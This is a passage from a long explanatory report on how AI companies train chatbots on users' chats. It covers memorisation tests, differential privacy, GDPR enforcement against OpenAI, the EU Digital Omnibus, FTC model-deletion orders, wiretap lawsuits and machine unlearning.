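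OpenAI could test whether a model can repeat text from users' chats without exposing anyone's messages. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method. Engineers add an invented sentence to the training data, such as "My locker code is 418302977". After training, they rank all possible nine-digit codes by the probability the model assigns to each. The planted code's "exposure" is log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code). If the planted code ranks first out of a billion, its exposure is about 30. If the model learned nothing about the code, its exposure would average about 1.4. A company that planted a few hundred such sentences among its users' chats and published the results would tell the public more than any general assurance that its models do not store text.

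### Differential privacy

Tests can find only leaks that somebody thinks to look for. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It requires that training be nearly as likely to produce any given model whether or not a particular person's data were included.

For chats, the right unit is the user. Let *D* be the full set of training chats and *D*′ the same set without any of one woman's messages. Training involves some randomness, so each set could produce many possible models. A training method *T* is differentially private at the level of users if, for every pair of sets like this and every collection of outcomes *S*,

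P(*T*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*T*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Epsilon (ε) sets how much one person can change the odds. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures, which engineers keep well below one divided by the number of users.

Suppose a model trained without the woman's messages would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing her miscarriage by coincidence. With ε = 1, including her messages can multiply that chance by at most e, or about 2.7, so it stays below three in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the limit is e⁸, or about 2,981 times, which allows a chance of roughly 0.3%. If the chance without her messages were one in a hundred, because friends had already discussed the miscarriage online, ε = 1 would still limit it to about 2.7%, but ε = 8 would allow more than 99.9%, making the guarantee nearly worthless.

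These are upper limits, and one person's data usually has a far smaller effect. A model trained with ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but the reassurance then comes from testing rather than from the mathematical guarantee that was the reason for using differential privacy.

Engineers achieve the guarantee by limiting each user's influence and masking the rest with noise. At each step of training, the software works out how each user's messages would change the parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes from many users and adds enough random noise to mask any one of them. The noise needed does not grow with the number of users. Relative to what the users have in common, it is therefore a thousand times smaller in an average over a million users than in an average over a thousand. A company with hundreds of millions of users is unusually well placed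 to do this.

Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Using differential privacy only to fine-tune a model on chats should lower quality much less, because the model would already have learned English and arithmetic from public text.

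VaultGemma's guarantee also covers less than a user might assume. It protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than each person. Someone whose chats filled 50 sequences would have a much weaker guarantee of ε = 100, and e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits. Users therefore can't tell much from a company's claim that it trained a model with differential privacy unless the company gives both epsilon and the unit it applies to.

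*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups with little data. This happens because the method hides whatever only a few people do. If the data includes only one Faroese speaker, for example, protecting that person makes the model worse at Faroese.

Google uses user-level differential privacy for the small models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. No large chatbot company appears to have announced using it to train its main models on chats. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes masking personal details, removing duplicates and using synthetic data. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but none of these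 steps limits how much a model can learn from one person.

Even a strong guarantee would not stop reviewers from reading the chats before training begins. It would also protect users better than the people they write about. If thirty employees complain to a chatbot about Mrs Adeyemi, removing any one employee's chats would change the model little, and the model may still learn what they all said. The effective limit for her could be thirty times the stated epsilon.

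### Repeating a passage and absorbing a style

Most of these tests check whether a model repeats a passage, such as a sentence, a phone number or a page of a novel. Training on chats can also change how a model writes without making it repeat any passage. If a company trained a companion chatbot on conversations in which users comforted it, and each other, after a death, the chatbot might learn to write short sentences, avoid advice and ask about the dead person by name. It could still pass every test for memorisation, because it would not be repeating anyone's words.

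Whether this wrongs anyone depends on how many people the style came from. If thousands of users write in much the same way, none of them has a strong claim to it, but a single person could have a stronger claim to their own manner. If a man always ended his messages to his daughter with "mind the stairs, captain", a chatbot that used the phrase would be repeating a passage. If it copied only his mixture of fussing and mock formality, a search for matching words would find nothing, though his daughter might recognise him just as quickly.

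Researchers could adapt the counterfactual test to measure this. They would train some models with a person's messages and some without, and compare how closely each group's replies resembled that person's writing, perhaps using software for identifying anonymous authors. The measure *M* would be resemblance instead of accuracy. A clear difference would show that the style came from the person's messages rather than from a general way of talking learned elsewhere.

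User-level differential privacy would limit the copying of one person's style, since its guarantee covers every outcome of training, not just quotations. It would not stop a model from learning a style that many users share, because the model would still learn it if any one user's messages were removed.

Companies also shape style on purpose. Project Lily's reviewers read real conversations and mark down replies that flatter, condescend or claim human experience, which helps shape the character ChatGPT presents. If a user writes about her miscarriage and a reviewer finds the reply cold, her message might contribute to that character. No test of memorisation would detect her contribution, and she could not discover it herself.

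## ChatGPT in Europe: the Italian fine, its annulment and the proposed training rule

The woman who wrote about her miscarriage cannot find out whether her message changed ChatGPT. Her rights in Europe do not depend on that, because a company needs a legal ground before it trains on a personal message. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided in 2024 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal ground. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether it was right.

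### The ban, the fine and the annulment

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. By the end of the month the Garante had temporarily banned the service in Italy. OpenAI responded within weeks by introducing a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

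Several other national authorities opened investigations that spring, but only the Garante reached a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about how it used their data and had not verified ages. It also found that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March leak or run a campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante later fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika.

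The finding about training was probably narrow. The Garante relied on two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 6 lists the permitted grounds for using personal data, and Article 5(2) requires a company to be able to show that it complies. A company can breach Article 5(2) by launching a product before it has chosen a ground, even if a valid one was available. So even if the fine had not been annulled, it might have left open whether OpenAI may train on chats today.

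OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the judges considered only the first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide.

Under the GDPR, a company with its main office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border data processing, while a company with no EU office can face every national authority separately. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings in January 2024, before this recognition, but issued the fine almost nine months after it.

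The Garante argued that it could still punish OpenAI for breaches that had ended before February 2024, and it sent Ireland the documents on those that were continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The opinion says that pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company gains a main establishment in the Union. The court added that the Garante's distinction would force an authority to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing whether it had the power to judge the case.

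That simple rule also helps companies under investigation. A foreign company can open an office in the country of its choice and, once the authority there recognises it, move the case away from the regulator that started it. Only a final decision prevents this, and the Garante had only a few weeks between opening its proceedings and losing jurisdiction over them. The court thought the issue new and difficult enough to divide the legal costs between the parties.

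OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine, but no court has found that its training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm therefore overstates the outcome when it calls it, in practical terms, a defeat on the merits for the Garante.

### The Irish file

Other national authorities had already sent their files on ChatGPT to Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is now the main authority that can decide the question about training. As late as June 2026, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Commission would "presumably" address the Italian allegations. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on OpenAI, and its progress is unclear.

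The Irish authority has acted faster against other companies, but those cases concerned public posts, not private chats. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on what its models could produce. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

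These interventions led companies to change their practices without a fine. But such agreements create no precedent, so a ChatGPT user in Dublin cannot learn from them whether OpenAI may train on her messages. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, the Data Protection Commission's September 2026 report on its supervision of AI companies, has chapters on legal basis and the right to object. It may help companies, but it does not replace a ruling on OpenAI.

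### The legal grounds applied to one message

If the woman who wrote about her miscarriage lives in Dublin, the company has three realistic grounds under Article 6 of the GDPR for training on her message: consent, contract and legitimate interest.

The GDPR also requires consent to be unambiguous, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, including a pop-up with the training switch already on. If she agreed, she could withdraw just as easily, but her withdrawal would not make earlier training unlawful.

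The contract ground covers whatever the company must do with the user's data to provide the service she signed up for. If she asks ChatGPT to draft an email, it has to process her message, but it doesn't have to train a later model on it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that a use of data qualifies only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the service. Training would be hard to justify under that standard, because business customers get much the same service without having their messages used this way.

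The remaining legal ground is legitimate interest, which Google relies on to improve its models with chats. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out its three conditions for companies that collect text from the web, and the same test applies to chats. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the person concerned must not override it.

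A company has a legitimate interest in improving its chatbot, even if it profits from doing so. It is harder to show that the company needs its users' chats for this. If it could achieve the same improvement with volunteers' chats or invented conversations, it does not need the chats of users who haven't volunteered.

The last condition calls for a balancing test. The company can point out that one message among millions has little effect on the model and that it tries to remove her name. But the message is intimate, and she probably did not expect anyone to use it for anything but her email. A company that claims an enormous benefit from training on everybody's chats also has to count the intrusion on all those people.

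In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB suggested safeguards that can tip the balance, such as letting people object without giving a reason and leaving time between collecting data and training on it so that they can object. It also warned that mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it. This matters for chatbots because few users seem to know that they can refuse.

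Training on a request for a lasagne recipe would probably pass the test, but training on the miscarriage message might well fail it. A company that applies one setting and one assessment to both is therefore using the case for training on the recipe request to justify training on the miscarriage message.

### When a company changes the purpose

If a company tells users from the start that it trains on their chats, it can say that training was one of its original purposes, though it still needs a legal ground. Scatter Lab, in South Korea, instead collected messages for one purpose and later found another use for them. Where the GDPR applies, a company that does this without consent for the new use must consider whether that use is compatible with the original purpose, under Article 6(4).

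The table applies the five factors in Article 6(4) to a service that had promised only to answer the woman's message and later decided to train on it.

| Factor | The miscarriage message |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Weak: training improves later replies but does nothing for her email |
| Context and relationship | She asked for help in private and could not negotiate the terms |
| Nature of the data | Her health, and details about five other people |
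| Possible consequences | Exposure is unlikely, but could be serious if her employer found out |
| Safeguards | Removing names helps, but the miscarriage probably stays in the text |

No single factor is decisive, but nearly all of them count against training here. If the message had been a question about French verbs, only the weak link between the purposes would count against it, and the company would have a much better case.

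### Health, sexual life and the right to object

Article 9 is a bigger obstacle for the company. It bans the use of data about health, sex life and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the information public. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so even a company that won the balancing test could not rely on it to use the miscarriage message.

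In the Meta case, the EU's highest court held that the ban can cover a whole collection of data containing a single sensitive item if the company gathers everything in bulk without separating it. The ban could therefore apply even to a company that has no interest in anyone's miscarriage and merely collects such details along with everything else. Read strictly, the ruling would make it unlawful to train on almost any large set of chats without explicit consent. It would cause similar problems for text from the web, which helps explain why AI companies want the law changed.

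Article 21 gives people a right to object to uses of their data based on legitimate interest, for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. ChatGPT's training switch requires no reason but covers only new conversations, while an Article 21 objection can also cover messages the company has already stored. If the woman's objection to training on a stored message succeeded, she could also have the message deleted. Her partner Colm has the same right over what she wrote about him, but he would have to learn of it first.

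### When a trained model contains personal data

Applying these rules to a finished model is harder than deleting a stored chat. In 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024*.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and very unlikely that ordinary questions could bring such data out, even by accident. It rejected the idea that every model is anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. An authority has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer has to produce the evidence, such as records of how it filtered the data, any use of differential privacy and the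 results of simulated attacks.

The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues attacked would have had great difficulty meeting this demanding standard. The test also applies to the model as a whole, so a model that can reproduce a stranger's phone number is not anonymous, even if it retains nothing about the miscarriage.

The effect of unlawful training on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the developer runs the model itself, an authority must decide case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. Another business that builds the model into its own product must make reasonable checks on how the developer obtained the data, including whether a court or authority has found a breach.

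If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training broke the GDPR. A company could therefore train on the woman's message without any legal ground and keep the improved model, so long as the model could not reveal anything about her or anyone else. An authority could still fine the company for the training. The EDPB also said that authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if a narrower measure would not be enough, the model.

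This is sensible if the aim is to prevent exposure. It offers much less protection to the mathematician Andreas Thom or Crisis Text Line's texters, who could object to the use itself. The opinion is also incomplete for private chats, because the EDPB did not analyse Article 9 or the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

### How the training rule returned

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission's version kept the balancing test and required safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

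In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the Commission's separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the news service Agence Europe (2026), they favoured the article on AI as long as it came with safeguards.

Governments were less sure. The Council of the EU, in which they negotiate, kept the article in its first draft, but Latvia objected that the GDPR is meant to treat all technologies alike, in comments published in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The objection is reasonable, because a bank that analyses customers' letters with ordinary statistics would have no such article to rely on. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that the article could create a presumption in favour of large-scale data reuse.

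The Council's draft of 15 April dropped the new article. The title of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* proved premature. The proposed article was still missing in June, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that what remained of the Commission's reforms had mostly moved into recitals (the explanatory passages of a law) and future EDPB guidance.

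Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July. By September, a leaked Irish draft had restored the article as Article 88bis, as the Austrian privacy group noyb reported in *KI* (2026). Teachers' unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that companies could use students' and teachers' data. Ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a revised text on 21 October.

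Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany did so because its government wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and a study of the package's likely effects, not to defend chatbot users. Comments that noyb published in September show that the German government sought to restrict people's rights against AI companies further.

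### The Council's safeguards

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's text would let a company process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

The Council wants a narrower exception to Article 9 for sensitive data. Training data could contain health details only if the company had not set out to collect them. A company that found such details would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in the model's replies or reaching third parties.

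For the miscarriage message, this protection depends on how thoroughly the company searches for health details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter does not detect them, so a company that relied on it would find nothing to delete. It is also doubtful that health details are "incidental" in chats with a service that people regularly ask about their health. A duty to search for such messages before training would protect the woman much better than a duty to delete only those the company happens to find.

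The Council kept the definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, which would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A company that bought chats without names could then fall outside the GDPR. Much would depend on how authorities judged the recipient's ability to identify people, now that AI agents can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous text. Contractors who process data on another company's behalf would remain covered.

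The Council's position is not law, so the existing rules apply until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text. They can negotiate one only after Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps there as still far apart.

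### "Digital expropriation" and the case against opt-in

In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights, including those of people who never used an AI service or who typed their messages decades ago. It dismisses the safeguards because they repeat existing duties.

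This argument is partly convincing. Article 21 already gives people a right to object to training based on legitimate interest, so repeating it adds nothing. That right also requires a reason connected with the person's own situation, so it is weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's version. The point about old messages is stronger. Someone who messaged a friend on a social network in 2009 could not have expected the company to train a chatbot on the message, and probably no longer remembers it well enough to object.

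But noyb overstates the change when it says that processing for AI would automatically become lawful. If Cornelißen's summary is accurate, companies would still have to pass the balancing test, and the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can support AI training in some cases. However, courts and authorities might treat the new article as a sign that companies should usually pass the test. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that the article creates no such presumption. For intimate chats, the exception for sensitive data may matter more, because it would relax a ban that currently has no exception for legitimate interest.

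Supporters of the change want legal certainty. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the package would cut costs and help innovation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The web analytics company SealMetrics argues that consent is impractical for AI training because datasets contain billions of items, developers cannot contact everyone whose data they collect from the web, and they would have to retrain the model if someone withdrew consent.

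A chatbot company can ask users for consent on screen while they are typing, whereas contacting the people who wrote text on the web is difficult. One answer can cover all of a user's future conversations, so the number of chats is no obstacle. Withdrawing consent is less disruptive than SealMetrics suggests, because it does not make earlier training unlawful. The company would have to leave the person's chats out of the next model, which it already does for people who opt out. Erasing personal data that the finished model had memorised would be harder, but the company can face demands to do so under legitimate interest too.

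Companies have a better argument when they say that too few people, or too narrow a group, would opt in. If a service had 300 million users and 2% opted in, it would have six million volunteers. They would provide many conversations in English but perhaps very few in Maltese. The company could ask more Maltese speakers, explain why their chats are useful or pay them. These options cost more than using chats by default, but they are not impractical.

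Opt-in fails more clearly for the people users write about, because a company that had to ask everyone named in every chat could hardly train on chats at all. The company needs another legal ground to use these people's data, most plausibly legitimate interest, but that ground does not cover Colm's sensitive data. Requiring the woman's consent and removing what she wrote about other people would protect her and Colm better than either measure alone, though companies' current filters would often leave enough detail for Colm's parents to recognise him.

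## United States orders to delete data and the models trained on it

No general federal privacy law in the United States requires a company to have a legal ground for training on users' chat messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal authority on consumer privacy, relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has used this ban and a children's privacy law to make companies delete data. In some cases it has also ordered model deletion, which requires a company to destroy a model it trained on data it wrongly obtained or kept.

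The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed against Amazon, gives the legal tests for deception and unfairness. A company deceives people if it misrepresents or misleadingly omits an important fact. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

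A company that promised never to train on chats and then trained on the miscarriage message would clearly meet the legal test for deception. If its privacy policy disclosed the training, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness instead, which is harder. The agency would need to show substantial injury even if no stranger had seen the message, and the company would reply that the woman could have opted out. She could answer that she didn't know about the training. American law therefore gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

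### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them and turned it on for everyone. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos between 2017 and 2019 to develop its own face recognition technology. It used the final version in Ever and offered it to businesses, under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and payments.

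The FTC accused Everalbum of breaking two promises. The company had implied that it used face recognition only if users turned it on, but until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. It had also said it would delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

Neither accusation concerned training, but the settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, required Everalbum to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with faces or other biometric information from Ever's users. The company had 30 days to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and 90 days to delete the models, and had to confirm both under penalty of perjury. The settlement required no payment, and the FTC made it final in 2021.

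The FTC's order also covered the last model, which Everalbum had trained only on photos from users who had turned face recognition on or clicked "Yes" in a pop-up. The pop-up asked whether Ever could use the technology to make albums of them and their friends, not whether the company could use their faces to build a security product. In effect, the FTC enforced something close to purpose limitation without a law that requires it. For future training, Everalbum had to explain every purpose to users in a notice separate from its privacy policy and get their express consent.

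About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered the pop-up refused face recognition, compared with 7% of chatbot users who had opted out of training in the survey cited by Tao and colleagues. People may object more to face recognition than to training on chats, but the difference suggests that some people who would refuse if asked directly don't change a default setting.

According to Weil (2021), Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair of the FTC, argued that companies should give up the benefits of misused data just as they give up money made by deception. The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. But Biometric Update notes that earlier settlements let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved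 with illegally obtained data. Everalbum's punishment was also milder than it sounds, because Ever had already closed and Paravision stayed in business.

### Kurbo's data on children's weight

The next case concerned data collected without permission rather than a broken promise. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app collected their names, email addresses and birth dates, and tracked their food intake, activity and weight.

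The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it require companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were over 13. Hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates in the app and were still able to use it. Some parents could read about the data collection only by clicking a link buried among others. The companies also kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

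In March 2022 a federal court approved a settlement under which WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million. They had to delete the information they had collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents agreed to let them keep it. They also had to destroy any "affected work product". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that this term covered models and algorithms developed with the data. The FTC's announcement does not describe any model, so it is unclear how much the companies lost. A Kurbo executive denied wrongdoing and said the company had never sold children's data, according to NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children?* (2022).

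### Alexa's recordings of children

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest of the three cases to a chatbot. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon saved a recording and a transcript of each request, kept them forever by default, and used them to improve Alexa for everyone. Children's recordings were particularly valuable for this because children speak differently from adults.

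Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's recordings at any time. Until mid-2019, however, pressing "delete recording" removed only the audio. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen, but Amazon kept a copy and could still use it to improve its products. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and roughly half had no business need for it.

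Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, improve speech recognition and let parents review the recordings. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that none of these purposes required keeping recordings forever. The same argument applies to chatbots, since a company may need some old conversations to train a model without needing to keep all of them indefinitely.

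Amazon settled in 2023 without admitting the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty, equal to about 35 minutes of its revenue, which the FTC put at more than $380 billion a year. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required Amazon to delete recordings when users or parents asked, and to delete children's data from profiles that had been inactive for 18 months unless a parent objected. It also barred Amazon from using the deleted data to create or improve any later model.

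When the case was announced, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", according to EPIC. However, the order expressly allowed Amazon to keep using any model it had made before it processed a deletion. For adults, the deletion rules also excluded recordings and transcripts that Amazon could not reasonably link to other personal information, so de-identifying a recording could exempt it.

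There may be a good reason to treat Amazon more leniently than Everalbum, since Alexa had hundreds of uses and many lawful recordings to learn from, whereas Everalbum's models depended heavily on the photos at issue. But if the FTC orders small companies to delete their models and fines large ones, companies have an incentive to grow quickly to a size at which the FTC seems unlikely to consider deletion.

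### Changed terms and the latest inquiries

On 13 February 2024, the FTC warned in a blog post that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes the conflict behind the warning, in which companies want more data than their existing privacy promises allow them to use. Anthropic's 2025 change was much more open, since existing users had to answer a pop-up and the new terms covered only new or resumed chats.

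Under President Trump, the FTC has removed many older posts about AI. Gizmodo reports that it deleted more than 300 posts from its website in March 2025, and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* describes further removals that autumn. The warning about changed terms seems to have survived, because the FTC's *Technology Blog* (2024) still lists it. Blog posts are not binding, and the ban on deceptive practices applies with or without the warning. Whether the FTC would bring such a case is less certain, since its present leadership, according to Proskauer, takes a more restrained view of the agency's powers.

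In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about those products. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Most of the questions concerned harm to children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop their characters and use or share personal information from conversations. Full answers about personal information could reveal much about training on chats.

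The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Privacy policies include promises about training, so the investigation could cover those promises, but the FTC has not publicly accused either company of unlawfully training on chats.

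### When a vendor becomes an outside listener

Private lawsuits have tested a different idea, that a company may be wiretapping a conversation that it can train on. The main case, *Ambriz v. Google*, began in October 2023. It concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which businesses use to answer customers' calls or help their staff answer them. The businesses included Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. The callers say that Google secretly transcribed and analysed their conversations.

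The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation without consent. Home Depot can't be an outsider to its own customer's call, and a machine that only records the call for Home Depot is arguably a tool. Courts disagree about when a software vendor counts as an outsider. Some require that the vendor actually use the conversation for its own purposes. Others require only that it could do so, for example by training its models on the call.

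The Northern District of California dismissed the first *Ambriz* complaint in June 2024 because the plaintiff had called Verizon, and the law exempts telephone companies and their agents. Other callers joined the case, and on 10 February 2025 Judge Rita Lin let an amended complaint proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that a vendor's ability to use the calls may be enough for a case to proceed at this stage, whether or not it uses them. Goodwin (2025) traces this reasoning to an earlier California case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*.

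The capability test is practical because callers cannot know at the start of a lawsuit what Google does with their calls internally. But it may be too broad, since almost any company that stores readable conversations for someone else could technically train on them, even if its contract forbids this. A better test might be whether the vendor has kept the right to use the conversations, which a court could check by reading the contract.

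Other judges have since adopted the capability test. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes one case, and Holland & Knight (2026) describes another, against the call analysis company Invoca. But a vendor's ability to use a conversation may not be enough for a plaintiff to win. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the shoe company Converse because the evidence showed at most that its vendor *could* read customers' chat messages, not that it had read them in transit. Aiello's legal critique, *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, contrasts *Ambriz* with another appeals court decision, which required actual harm.

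In June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint in *Ambriz*, arguing that its business customers had told callers that outside service providers would use the recordings. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports the callers' response that Google could not rely on those businesses' policies for consent. Google filed its final written reply on 10 September, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

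Training is more central in newer cases. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman whose call to a Chipotle restaurant was answered by a voice agent run by SoundHound. She had heard that the company would record the call, but says she did not know that an AI company would keep it to improve its models. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence. Another lawsuit concerns Granola, a meeting notetaker that other participants cannot see. Under some subscriptions, Granola allegedly trains on anonymised meetings unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account have no setting to change, so they are in the same position as the woman's partner, Colm.

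In July 2026 a court dismissed a separate complaint about Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They also could not seek an order to stop the features, because they could turn them off themselves. They have since amended the complaint.

The wiretapping theory probably wouldn't help someone who writes to ChatGPT directly much, because OpenAI is the other party to that conversation rather than an outsider listening in. That person would need a different legal argument. The theory is more useful when a business puts another company's chatbot on its website, since a customer may think she is talking only to the business.

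### What withdrawal can achieve after training

If the woman withdraws her permission after the company has trained a model on her message, the company can delete the stored message, but doing so does not change the model's parameters. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

The ideal result is the model the company would have had without her message. Let *T*(*D*) again be the model trained on everyone's chats and *T*(*D*′) the model trained without hers. An unlearning method *U* is exact if *U*(*T*(*D*)) has the same probability distribution as *T*(*D*′), and approximate if the distributions are only close. Differential privacy with a small epsilon for each user achieves approximate unlearning in advance, because it leaves little of her influence to remove.

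Retraining the model from the beginning without her message would remove its influence completely, but this is very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper method, in which engineers divide the data into separate groups, train a model on each and combine the models' answers. If they divided users into 20 equal groups, one withdrawal would require retraining only one of the 20 models. But if 100 people chosen at random withdrew, a given group would have only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of being unaffected, so the company would probably have to retrain all 20. A company with a large chatbot could easily receive that many requests in a day. It could process them in batches, but each model would still be worse because it would be trained on less data.

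Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. A simple version runs training in reverse to make the woman's words less probable. It also continues training on other text so that the model can still write English. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage, as measured by membership inference. The methods often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when requests were repeated.

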